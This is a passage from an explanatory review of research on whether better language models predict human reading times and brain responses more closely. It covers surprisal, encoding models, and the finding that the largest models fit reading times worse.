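# Do more capable language models process language more like humans?

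## What do capability and alignment with humans mean here, and how are they measured?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each word is to come next in a text. Human readers do something comparable. They read predictable words faster than unpredictable ones, and their brains respond less strongly to predictable words. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, cite evidence for both effects. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have used language models' probabilities as a stand-in for readers' expectations, and the models have since improved greatly. Researchers have reported both that better models are more like human readers and that they are less like them, sometimes from the same reading data. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted as improvement and what they counted as likeness.

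The usual word for this likeness is alignment, which has a different meaning in AI safety. In reading and brain research, alignment with humans is a measured similarity between a model and human behaviour or brain activity. In AI safety, alignment means getting a system to act on the values and intentions of the people it serves. A model could closely match the pauses of human readers and still give dangerous advice. Some papers use the word in both senses. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 brain-imaging studies, uses "alignment" for the similarity between models and brains, and "human alignment" for the extra training that brings a model's output into line with what people expect.

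### Predicting the next word

Given the words *cream and*, a language model assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (Trott, Michaelov and colleagues, 2026) uses this phrase to explain the oldest method, the n-gram model. To estimate the probability of *sugar*, the model divides the number of times *cream and sugar* occurs in a large collection of text by the number of times *cream and* occurs. This method handles rare phrases poorly. If *feed my iguana* never occurs in the collection, *iguana* gets a probability of zero or close to it after *feed my*, even if the collection often mentions people feeding snakes.

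A neural language model avoids this problem by representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that are used in similar ways. Because *iguana* and *snake* have similar lists, what the model learns about one carries over to the other. The model passes these lists through layers of adjustable weights to predict the next word. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Today's large language models are neural models, nearly all built on a design called the Transformer, which can draw on thousands of earlier words at once. Their vocabularies consist of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words.

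Researchers could also measure predictability with the cloze task, in which volunteers fill in the blank after a phrase such as *I purchased a*. A word's predictability is the share of volunteers who write it. This works for likely words, but Oh and Linzen estimate that reliably comparing two unlikely ones would take many millions of participants, because hardly anyone writes either. A language model assigns a probability to both with no extra work.

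The number that researchers actually use is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next:

$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1})$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Take a text of three words, and suppose a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32. Their surprisals are 1, 3 and 5 bits. The average is 3 bits, and the model's perplexity on the text is 2 raised to that average, which is 8. Loosely speaking, the model was as uncertain as if it had faced eight equally likely words at each step. For a text of *N* words the formula is

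$$\text{perplexity} = \Big(\prod_t P(w_t \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1})\Big)^{-1/N} = 2^{\text{average surprisal}}$$

Lower perplexity means better prediction. When a model splits a word into several tokens, researchers add up the surprisals of the pieces.

Perplexity depends on the text and the vocabulary as well as the model. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, point out that two models' perplexities are comparable only if both models choose from the same set of possible next words. They allow one exception, when the model with the larger vocabulary has the lower perplexity. That model is certainly the better predictor, because it had more words to choose from.

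### Four yardsticks of capability

Capability is how well a model performs in general. Researchers estimate it from parameter count, amount of training text, perplexity or benchmark scores. These measures tend to be correlated, but they can diverge, so a finding that holds for one may not hold for another.

The number of parameters, or adjustable weights, is the easiest measure of a model's capability to look up, but it is only a rough guide. Trott and colleagues note that an n-gram model that looks at three words at a time, with a vocabulary of 10,000, would in theory need about a trillion parameters. That is more than six hundred times as many as GPT-2 XL, a neural model OpenAI released in 2019, but nobody would expect the n-gram model to predict as well.

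Training text matters separately from model size. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) compared seventeen models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. The smallest GPT-2 model and the smallest model in Meta's OPT family have nearly the same size and architecture. But OPT was trained on an estimated 180 billion tokens, compared with about 15 billion for GPT-2, and at matched sizes the OPT models generally had lower perplexity.

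Perplexity comes closest to what training directly improves. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which included the company's own figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed those figures for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on one fixed set of OpenAI's source code. The logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The fixed test set makes the years comparable, but the result is for source code, which is very different from the stories and newspaper articles in reading experiments. Oh and Schuler took a more direct approach, computing each model's perplexity on the same texts their human subjects had read.

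Benchmarks are exams with right and wrong answers. The classic example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, where blind guessing gets 25%; GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the practical maximum at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Near that limit, scores no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it depends less on any one exam.

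Perplexity and benchmark scores diverge because developers train models in stages. A base model has learned only to predict the next token. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of instructions and good responses, and developers usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that pretraining loss (perplexity in another form) describes the raw model and does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, where a model learns to solve science problems and write code. Later training can therefore raise a model's exam results greatly without changing the base model's perplexity. If that training doesn't change how closely the model resembles human readers, the resemblance will appear to keep up with capability when capability is measured by perplexity,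 but to lag behind when it is measured by benchmark scores.

### Measuring how people read

The oldest comparison with humans uses reading speed. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each new word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera records how long a person's eyes rest on each word of ordinary text. Models can also be compared with people's judgements about sentences and the mistakes people make, but reading times provide more data, with a measurement for nearly every word.

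Studies in this area often use two collections of English reading data. The Natural Stories corpus has self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories totaling 10,245 tokens. By design, the stories include grammatical constructions that are rare in everyday English. The Dundee corpus has eye-tracking data from only ten people, but they read 67 newspaper editorials totaling 51,501 tokens. Researchers clean the data before using them. Oh and Schuler, for example, dropped self-paced times under 100 milliseconds or over 3 seconds, along with readers who got three or fewer comprehension questions right. After cleaning, they had 770,102 observations from Natural Stories and 195,507 from Dundee.

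A word's surprisal is only one of the things that slow a reader down. Long words and rare words take more time, and difficulty at one word often spills over onto the next. So researchers fit two regressions to the same reading times. The baseline regression predicts each time from features such as the word's length, its position and its frequency. The full regression has all of these plus the model's surprisal for the word, and usually for the word before it as well. Each regression gives a probability distribution over possible reading times, centred on its prediction, and the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that it gave to the time the person really took. The gain from adding surprisal, averaged over all the measurements, is the reading-time fit:

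$$\Delta LL = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \left[\ell_{\text{full}}(t) - \ell_{\text{baseline}}(t)\right]$$

Suppose a reader spent 400 milliseconds on a word, the baseline predicted 300, the full regression predicted 350, and both assumed a typical error of 100. With a normal distribution, the gain on that word is (100² − 50²) / (2 × 100²) = 0.375. On other words surprisal will make the prediction worse, and the gain will be negative. A positive average gain means that the model's surprisals carry information about human reading that length, position and frequency do not. Wilcox and colleagues call this quantity psychometric predictive power, and *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) calls it cognitive fit.

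Adding a predictor can never make a regression fit its own data worse, so the fairest test scores the regressions with and without it on data that neither has seen. Wilcox and colleagues split their data into ten parts and scored each part with regressions fitted to the other nine. They averaged the scores per word because their datasets differed greatly in size and a total would have favoured the largest. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) fitted its regressions to about half of each dataset and scored them on a separate quarter.

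Baselines differ between studies. Oh and Schuler's baseline included word length and position, plus details of the eye movements for eye-tracking data, but not word frequency. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) used a baseline that included frequency, which was estimated from about 33 billion tokens of text. Frequent words also tend to have low surprisal, so including frequency leaves less for surprisal to explain. Comparing figures across studies therefore reveals little, and the ranking of models within a single study is more informative.

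These regressions usually assume that every extra bit of surprisal slows the reader by the same amount, and the data broadly support this. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets, which found that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. But a linear regression can rescale its predictors freely. If a model halved every surprisal in the three-word example, to 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 bits, its perplexity would fall from 8 to about 2.8, but the regression would double the slope and fit the reading times exactly as well as before. Better prediction changes the reading-time fit only if it changes how surprising the words are relative to one another.

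### Recording the brain

The other kind of comparison uses the internal activity of both models and people. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, for instance, starts from an apparent match between a model's activity for each word of a text and the activity in a human brain processing the same text.

Most of the brain recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. A scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, a couple of millimetres across, and measures each one every second or two. Blood responds slowly, over 3 to 6 seconds, so each measurement mixes the effects of many words. Electrocorticography (ECoG) avoids this problem by using electrodes placed directly on the surface of the brain to record electrical activity with fine resolution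 in both space and time. But as *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language* (2022) explains, the procedure is invasive, so the data come only from people who need it for medical reasons. Samples are therefore small. For *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, nine participants listened to a 30-minute podcast.

Researchers often restrict the comparison to the language network, a set of mainly left-sided frontal and temporal areas that respond selectively to language. They find it by scanning a person reading sentences and then strings of made-up words, such as *redention zood cre*, and looking for areas that respond more to the sentences. The standard measure in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) is the difference between a voxel's two responses, calculated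 separately for each person because the areas' locations vary slightly. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, used this kind of task with 772 people to study language-responsive areas outside the core network.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) summarises the view that the brain's language network responds to spoken and written language alike, reacts as much to grammar as to word meaning, and is distinct from the areas that handle other kinds of thought, but notes that this view is somewhat controversial. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to reason, draw on world knowledge and understand intentions. If the language network mostly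 serves formal competence, there is no particular reason to expect a model that has become much better at mathematics to predict that network's activity any better.

### From text to brain score

The standard tool for comparing a model with a brain is the encoding model, a regression that predicts brain recordings from a language model's internal activity on the same text. Of the 25 studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, 22 used one. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) describes a large example in which three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner, yielding roughly 33,000 measurements for every voxel.

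The researchers first run the text of the same stories through a language model. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each word, called features. The smallest OPT model has 768 features per layer, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, has 12,288. Words occur at irregular times but the scanner records at fixed intervals, so the researchers resample the features to the times of the scans. Because the blood response is slow, they give the regression four copies of the features, delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, and it estimates how much weight to give each delay. This makes 3,072 predictors for the smallest model and 36,864 for OPT's 66-billion-parameter model, which is more than the number of measurements.

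An ordinary regression with that many predictors could reproduce its training data perfectly, noise included, and would then fail on anything new. Ridge regression guards against this by charging a price for large weights. For each voxel it finds the weights *w* that minimise

$$\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where *y* is the voxel's recorded activity, *X* holds the delayed features and λ sets the price. There is a separate set of weights for every voxel, every person and every layer of the language model.

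To test the regression, researchers use it to predict the brain's responses to stories that were not used to fit it, then correlate the predictions with the recordings. Antonello and colleagues averaged this correlation over all the voxels of the cortex and kept the best layer for each language model. Keeping the best layer is common, but it can slightly favor models with more layers. If the same test data are used both to choose the layer and to report the score, a model with 96 layers gets 96 chances at a lucky result, compared with 12 for a model with 12 layers.

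Alignment scores depend heavily on how researchers hold out the test data. Antonello and colleagues held out complete stories, a contiguous split. A shuffled split instead scatters sentences from one passage across the training and test sets. Neighbouring sentences share a topic, and the scanner's signal changes slowly, so a regression can do well on a test sentence just because it was trained on the sentences next to it. A high score under a shuffled split may therefore have very little to do with language.

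Even a perfect model could not predict the noise in a recording. Repeating the same story helps, because averaging the responses cancels some of the noise, and the repeats also show how much is left. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best correlation that any model could reach:

$$CC_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{NP}{SP}}}$$

Here *N* is the number of repeats, *NP* the power of the noise and *SP* the power of the repeatable signal. If the noise has ten times the power of the signal, the ceiling is 0.30 with one playing of the story and 0.71 with ten. An encoding model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the ten-play average would reach about half the ceiling. Dividing by a very small ceiling can inflate the result absurdly, so Antonello and colleagues treated any ceiling below 0.25 as 0.25.

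The term brain score can mean either the plain correlation or the correlation divided by the ceiling. Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard (2023), in *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, trace the divided version to a study of 43 models, while López-Cardona and colleagues use the term for the accuracy of the mapping in general. A brain score of 0.5 can therefore be an excellent raw correlation or only half of a low ceiling. Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed more than 30 studies and found that even those using the same metric were hard to compare, because their datasets and procedures differed. They also warn about a more lenient metric, pairwise matching, which checks only whether a prediction is closer to the right recording than to a wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. In one reanalysis they discuss, only this metric gave positive results.

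A brain score should be compared with a baseline as well as a ceiling. The baseline is the score of an untrained model with the same design but random weights. This model has learned nothing about language, but its features still reflect which words occurred and in what order, and a regression can use that information to predict brain responses. Learning can explain only the amount by which the trained model's score exceeds this baseline.

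Representational similarity analysis, the main alternative to the encoding model, does not fit a regression. It takes a set of sentences, say 100, and measures how different the brain's responses are for each of the 4,950 possible pairs. It does the same with the language model's features, then measures how well the two sets of differences agree. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the field's standard measures. Because nothing is fitted, a language model cannot score higher just by giving a regression more features to use. In its plain form, though, the method counts every feature equally, so a language model that contains all the brain-relevant information along with much else can score badly, where an encoding model would have picked out the useful part.

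### Tracking, levelling off and diverging

If models' scores on comparisons with humans keep rising with capability over the whole range, alignment with humans tracks capability. Early brain studies suggested that the better a model predicts words, the better its activity maps onto the brain's. But rising scores don't prove that models are becoming more like humans. In brain studies, larger models also have more features, which may improve a regression's fit whether or not the network has learned anything more human.

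Alignment scores level off when they rise for a while and then stay the same, within the margin of error, as models keep improving. The models may have become as human-like as next-word prediction can make them. The measurement may also be the limit, because scores are close to the noise ceiling or there are too few recordings to support a regression with tens of thousands of predictors. A capability benchmark can also saturate. When strong models all score near the top of an exam like MMLU, their points cluster at the right-hand edge of the graph, which hides real differences in capability.

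Diverging means that the scores fall as capability rises. Inverse scaling is the general name for a measure getting worse as models get larger or better trained. One graph can show several of these patterns. Oh and Linzen plot reading-time fit for a wide range of models, and it rises and then falls as prediction improves. Two studies that sampled opposite ends of that curve would correctly report opposite findings for their own models. In an encoding model, a decline can also be an artefact, since a regression with more predictors than measurements may do worse on new data even if the features are better. Reading-time fit does not have that problem, because a model of any size supplies one surprisal for each word.

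## Do models that predict words better also predict reading times better?

Until about 2020, the answer seemed to be yes. Psychologists had mostly estimated surprisal with n-gram models, which predict words much worse than people do, and nobody knew how much the poor predictions distorted the results. *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function* (Goodkind and Bicknell, 2018) investigated this by comparing seven models of very different quality on the same reading data. Four were n-gram models that looked back between one and four words. One was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary of it. The other two averaged the LSTM's probabilities with those of the 5-gram model. All seven were trained on about 0.8 billion words of news text.

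Goodkind and Bicknell used 289,726 gaze durations from the Dundee corpus, each the time between a reader's eyes first landing on a word and first leaving it. The weakest model, which used only one previous word, had a perplexity of 291 on the Dundee text, and its surprisals raised the log-likelihood of the reading times by 151. The best blend had a perplexity of 73 and raised the log-likelihood by 284. A straight line through the seven models accounted for 94% of the variation in these gains.

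That line is based on ten readers and seven models, two of which are mixtures of two others. Goodkind and Bicknell also scored each regression on the data they had fitted it to. One model, the LSTM, was clearly off the line. It predicted words far better than the 5-gram model (a perplexity of 113 against 169), but its gain in predicting reading times was almost identical (231 against 228).

Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise on a larger scale and scored their regressions on held-out data. They trained more than two dozen models of four designs, on at most 42 million tokens each, and tested them on three English collections, Dundee, Natural Stories and Brown. Models with lower perplexity tended to fit reading times better on all three. Within groups of models trained on similar amounts of text, the relationship was significant in three groups and just short of significance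 in the group with the most text (p = 0.07). They also gave the models 34 tests of grammar and found that the scores were unrelated to reading-time fit after controlling for perplexity. N-gram models again fit reading times better than their perplexity predicted. On Dundee, 5-gram models with small training sets had about twice the perplexity of the neural models and still fit the reading times better.

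### The reversal

GPT-2 was trained on far more text than any of these models. In 2022, Oh, Clark and Schuler tested its four released sizes. The smallest model's surprisals fit reading times best, and the fit got worse with each increase in size. The four models share a design and a training set, so they differ in little besides size. But this was a follow-up analysis in a paper about a different question, and the team didn't test the trend for significance.

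Oh and Schuler then added five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models to the four GPT-2 models. In all three families, on both Natural Stories and Dundee, each larger model had better perplexity but fit reading times worse than the next smallest. The trend was significant in five of the six comparisons. The exception was GPT-2 on Natural Stories (p = 0.07), where there were only four models.

The pattern was less consistent across model families. The OPT models, which had more training data and lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of the same size, generally fit reading times better, consistent with the older finding that lower perplexity goes with a better fit. But the GPT-Neo models, trained on even more text, did no better than OPT. The reversal is a solid finding about models that differ only in size, but it doesn't show that, of any two models, the one with lower perplexity will fit reading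 times worse.

Two datasets, one with only ten readers, are also weak evidence for a general claim. The broadest English evidence comes from *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024), the six-dataset analysis that found reading time rising in a straight line with surprisal. It compared fewer models: an n-gram model, a model built on grammar rules, GPT-2 small, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-3. Its regressions allowed surprisal to affect reading time along any curve, so a model could not do worse merely because its surprisals did not have a straight-line relationship with reading time. GPT-2 small predicted reading times best. It significantly beat the n-gram and grammar models, which predict words worse than it does, and GPT-3, which has over a thousand times as many parameters and predicts words better.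 Its lead over GPT-J was not significant. Within this single analysis, then, reading-time predictions first improved and then worsened as models got better at predicting words. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same decline when surprisal is used to predict brain scans instead of reading times.

Larger models fit reading times less well than GPT-2 small in *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* (Liu and Mei, 2026). Liu and Mei ran the same analysis with GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on two English corpora: Natural Stories, which has self-paced reading times, and Provo, which has eye-tracking data from 84 people reading 55 short passages. On held-out data from Natural Stories, GPT-2 small raised the log-likelihood by 3.31 per thousand observations and the largest GPT-2 raised it by 2.38, or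 28% less. For gaze durations in Provo, the gains were 2.91 and 2.04, a difference of 30%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 predicted words best, with by far the lowest perplexity (7.4, against 30.6 for GPT-2 small), but its gains in log-likelihood were 40 to 50% below GPT-2 small's.

Adding a model's surprisal to the regression raised the share of variance explained by only 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model and the measure. Every model improved the predictions, but the larger ones improved them less. GPT-2 small also left room for improvement. In the Provo corpus, where 470 volunteers had done the cloze task, surprisal calculated from their guesses predicted eye movements better than surprisal from any language model.

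Liu and Mei also checked whether the way models split words into tokens could explain the reversal. Some researchers use only the surprisal of a word's first token instead of summing the surprisal of all its tokens. Summing worked better for every model and every measure, by a factor of 1.18 on Natural Stories and 1.46 for first fixation, which is how long the eyes rest on a word when they first land there. The reversal still appears with summed surprisal, so using only the first token can't be what produces it. The study was exploratory, with no preregistered analysis plan. Its two corpora differ in both their texts and how people read them, but that matters less here because both gave the same answer.

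A more worrying possibility is that the models had seen the reading texts in training, since most of them are online. A model that had memorised a passage would assign low surprisal to most of its words, and larger models memorise more. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched two large training collections for the texts of five English reading corpora. Only Provo had passages that appeared in full in both collections, and most of those occurred fewer than ten times. They then trained three models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on about 21 billion tokens that shared no more than 11 tokens in a row with any of the reading texts. The larger models still fit reading times worse on all five corpora. When they also trained the models on the reading texts, fit declined more steeply with size. The reversal therefore occurs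 without leakage, though leakage would exaggerate it.

### Where the curve turns

The models in the early and later studies differ in design, size and amount of training text. To find where the relationship reverses, researchers had to vary size and training text separately. They could do this with Pythia, a family of English models whose developers trained every size on the same text in the same order and saved copies during training. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, Oh and Schuler (2023) used the saved copies of eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, to calculate surprisals for Natural Stories and Dundee.

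For most of the models, fit to reading times rose early in training, peaked at step 1,000 (about two billion tokens) and then fell. At that point the larger models were not systematically better or worse than the smaller ones. By the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, the eight models ranked in exact order of size, with the smallest fitting best. Larger size therefore worsens the fit only when models are trained on a great deal of text.

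The two billion figure is rough. The developers saved copies at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so the true peak could lie anywhere between about one and four billion tokens. Oh and Schuler also left word frequency out of their baseline, and they acknowledge that including it might move the peak. Even so, the peak comes after far more language than a person encounters in childhood. Oh and Linzen estimate that a typical English-speaking child encounters no more than 100 million words by the age of 12, about a twentieth of two billion.

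Oh and Schuler trained eight more models for 10,000 steps, the largest of which was the size of the smallest Pythia. The smaller ones' fit to reading times peaked later, at around step 2,000, and then held steady instead of declining. At the end of training, a model with only two layers and 192 numbers per word fit best. Smaller models fit worse because they predicted words too poorly, while larger models fit worse despite predicting words better. Across models of every size, fit plotted against perplexity formed one continuous curve.

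The early and later findings both fit that curve. Goodkind and Bicknell's models were trained on 0.8 billion words and those of Wilcox and colleagues on at most 42 million tokens, so both groups are on the rising side. The released GPT-2 models are past the peak, and the OPT models are far past it. Oh and Linzen plot a wide range of models at many stages of training and find the same rise and fall on both Natural Stories and Dundee. They date the change in published results to around 2022, when researchers began using much more powerful models.

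The rise and fall doesn't depend on the regression method either. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) calculated plain correlations between surprisal and average reading time in the Provo corpus for ten Pythia models, the smallest with 14 million parameters. The correlations also rose and then fell during training, and were highest at about the point where the models' surprisals most resembled those of a simple n-gram model. This fits with the surprisingly good n-gram results from 2018 and 2020.

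It is less certain how far the decline continues, because the largest model in any of these comparisons is GPT-3, from 2020, and only Shain and colleagues tested it.

### Other languages and a whole novel

The evidence above is all from English. In *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages* (2023), Wilcox, Meister and colleagues trained 104 models from scratch, eight in each of 13 languages. The training sets ranged from one million tokens to all the text available in that language in a large Wikipedia collection. The human data came from MECO, a set of eye-tracking recordings of people reading short encyclopedia-style articles in their own languages. Models that predicted words better also fit gaze durations better in 11 of the 13 languages, all but Finnish and German. In ten of the languages, the correlation between a model's average surprisal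 and its fit was stronger than −0.9. An earlier study by Kuribayashi and colleagues had found that lower perplexity did not bring better fit in Japanese.

This result resembles the 2018 one, although it came out a year after the first reports of the reversal. Wilcox and colleagues say that their best models were far weaker than the ones in which others had found the reversal, so the curve would lead us to expect a rise. A stronger test is to keep the reading data and change the models. *A systematic evaluation of Dutch large language models' surprisal estimates* (Boeve and Bogaerts, 2025) describes such a test, in which Oh and Schuler looked for inverse scaling in 12 of the MECO languages. They found it in all but Dutch, Korean and, awkwardly, English.

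Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of reading measure. *Scaling in Cognitive Modelling* (de Varda and Marelli, 2023) compared four multilingual models, with 564 million to 4.5 billion parameters, on eye-movement data from ten languages. Larger models did worse on early measures, such as the first fixation, but better on late ones, which include time spent rereading a word. De Varda and Marelli take the late measures to reflect how readers fit a word into the meaning of the whole sentence. A study that reports only first fixations could therefore find that larger models do worse, while one that reports total reading time does not.

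The type of text seems to matter too. Boeve and Bogaerts compared 14 Dutch models, five multilingual models and a 5-gram model on three corpora of Dutch reading. In the first, 37 people read 200 separate sentences; in the Dutch part of MECO, 45 people read 12 paragraphs; and in GECO, 18 people each read half of an Agatha Christie novel. Overall, larger models fit reading times worse. Each additional 100 million parameters lowered the gain in log-likelihood by 0.023, presumably per thousand words, since the best gains were two or three per thousand.

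Models with seven billion parameters or more ranked near the bottom on sentences and paragraphs, where a model with 124 million parameters best predicted gaze durations. The trend reversed on the novel, where these larger models did noticeably better and a multilingual model with 7.8 billion parameters best predicted total reading time.

The models also differed in design and training data, though, and the largest could use up to 8,192 tokens of preceding text, against 1,024 for the small GPT-2 models. Boeve and Bogaerts therefore compared four pairs of similar models. In the most closely matched pair, two GPT-Neo models that differ only in their number of parameters (125 million and 1.3 billion), the smaller model fit reading times better on all three corpora, including the novel. In the other three pairs, the larger model fit better on the novel, though in one pair the difference was very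 small.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese*, removed most of these differences by building a Chinese counterpart to Pythia. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens and analysed 40 copies of each saved during training. Their eye-tracking data came from 30 people reading a detective novel, 98 reading news reports and 39 reading the Chinese articles in MECO. Two earlier studies had found that surprisal did not reliably improve predictions of Chinese reading. Zhu and colleagues had far more data and used models trained on Chinese, and surprisal improved their predictions in every case. Whether size helped depended on the text. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood for total reading time, averaged over the later part of training. The gains are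 totals, so they can be compared along a row but not down a column.

| Text | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The effect of training also depended on the text. On the news reports, the largest model's fit to total reading time peaked after about 2.5 billion tokens, close to the English figure, and then fell by 24%. On the encyclopedia-style articles, it peaked after less than 0.2 billion tokens and then fell by 85%. On the novel, it improved until about 13.5 billion tokens and then fell by only 3%. The news reports also showed the difference between early and late measures that de Varda and Marelli found. From the smallest model to the largest, the gain for first fixations fell by 42%, while the gain for total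 reading time rose slightly. On the encyclopedia-style articles, though, the fit got worse for every measure.

The larger models' better fit to the novel in Chinese is probably not explained by its being a story or by a long book giving them more context. All five Chinese models worked with at most 256 tokens at a time, and the larger ones still did better. The English version of Christie's novel was one of the five texts in the leakage-free test by Oh and colleagues, where larger models fit reading times worse, over a range of sizes in which the Chinese models' fit was still improving.

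Skimming doesn't explain the difference either, because people read the encyclopedia-style articles more slowly than the novel, at 359 milliseconds per word against 282. Skimming the factual texts would have made their eye movements depend less on how predictable each word was. The comparison includes only one novel, so Zhu and colleagues can't separate the effect of genre from that of the book's other features, such as being the hardest of the three texts to predict. A separate small model had a perplexity of 61 on the novel, 47 on the news reports and 32 on the encyclopedia-style articles, and extra model size went from helping to hurting in the same order.

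## Why do the largest models fit reading times worse?

Researchers have blamed the decline on several things that large, heavily trained models do and readers can't. The models may predict rare words too well, remember too much of their training text, recall earlier words on the page too accurately, or be too confident. Another proposal is that readers' eyes may move on before their brains have made full use of the context.

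### Which words go wrong

Oh and Schuler examined the errors of their seventeen regressions to find where larger models fit reading times worse. They sorted the words of Natural Stories and Dundee into grammatical groups, such as proper names, adjectives and the ends of embedded clauses, and looked for the group where the error grew fastest with model size. They then set that group aside and repeated the search on the remaining words. Proper names were among the top two groups for every model family on both corpora, and other nouns and adjectives also ranked high.

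The regressions underestimated reading times for these words, and did so by more for larger models. Readers take longer over a name like *Elvis Presley* than over a phrase like *a singer* because a name calls up many associations. But a language model can easily predict *Presley* after *Elvis*. In these groups of words, the largest model's average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's, a wider gap than in the text as a whole.

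The regressions predicted longer reading times than people showed for function words, such as modal verbs and conjunctions. Surprisal for these words hardly differed between models, and on modal verbs the gap between the smallest and largest was under 1 bit. The extra error comes from the regression, which uses one slope for all words.

Suppose, for example, that a reader slows by 4 milliseconds for each bit of surprisal. If the reader gives a name a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming next, its surprisal is about 10 bits and the reader slows by about 40 milliseconds. A large model that gives the name a 1 in 2 chance assigns it 1 bit. Suppose the model also predicts ordinary nouns somewhat better than the reader does, but function words equally well. The regression's fitted slope then rises from 4 to 6 milliseconds per bit to make up for the low surprisals on nouns.

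| Word (invented numbers) | Reader's surprisal | Real delay | Model's surprisal | Predicted delay | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function word | 2 bits | 8 ms | 2 bits | 12 ms | 4 ms too long |
| Ordinary noun | 9 bits | 36 ms | 6 bits | 36 ms | none |
| Name | 10 bits | 40 ms | 1 bit | 6 ms | 34 ms too short |

The steeper slope can't repair the fit, because the model cuts some surprisals far more than others.

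### Rare words

Names, nouns and adjectives tend to be rare, and Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) argued in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* that rarity is the underlying cause. They tested 25 models from four families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia) on four English datasets (Natural Stories, Dundee, Provo and GECO). Their regressions included word frequency, which the earlier error analysis had left out. They divided the words of each dataset into five groups by frequency. In all four datasets, the tendency of better-predicting models to make larger reading-time errors was significantly stronger for the rarest fifth of words than for any other group. The models' surprisals also differed most on those words.

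Copies of the eight Pythia models saved during training show when the problem begins. In the first 256 training steps, every model mainly learned to predict common words. Up to step 1,000, size made little difference, and getting better at rare words improved the fit to reading times. From step 2,000, the larger models pulled ahead on rare words while the smaller ones slowed down. Errors in predicting those words' reading times then began to grow, fastest for the largest models. This explains why both size and extra training worsen the fit, and why the fit peaks at around two billion tokens.

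To learn how larger models predict rare words so well, Oh and colleagues recalculated the surprisals of the rarest words while giving the Pythia models only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context. Surprisal rose for every model, and most for the largest ones, so they had been making more use of distant words. But even with nine tokens, the larger models predicted rare words better than the smaller ones, so they have also learned stronger associations between nearby words.

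In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, larger models also fit reading times worse on passages that weren't in their training data, so those associations don't come from having seen the test passages. Larger models must be picking up something more general about which words go together.

### Too much knowledge

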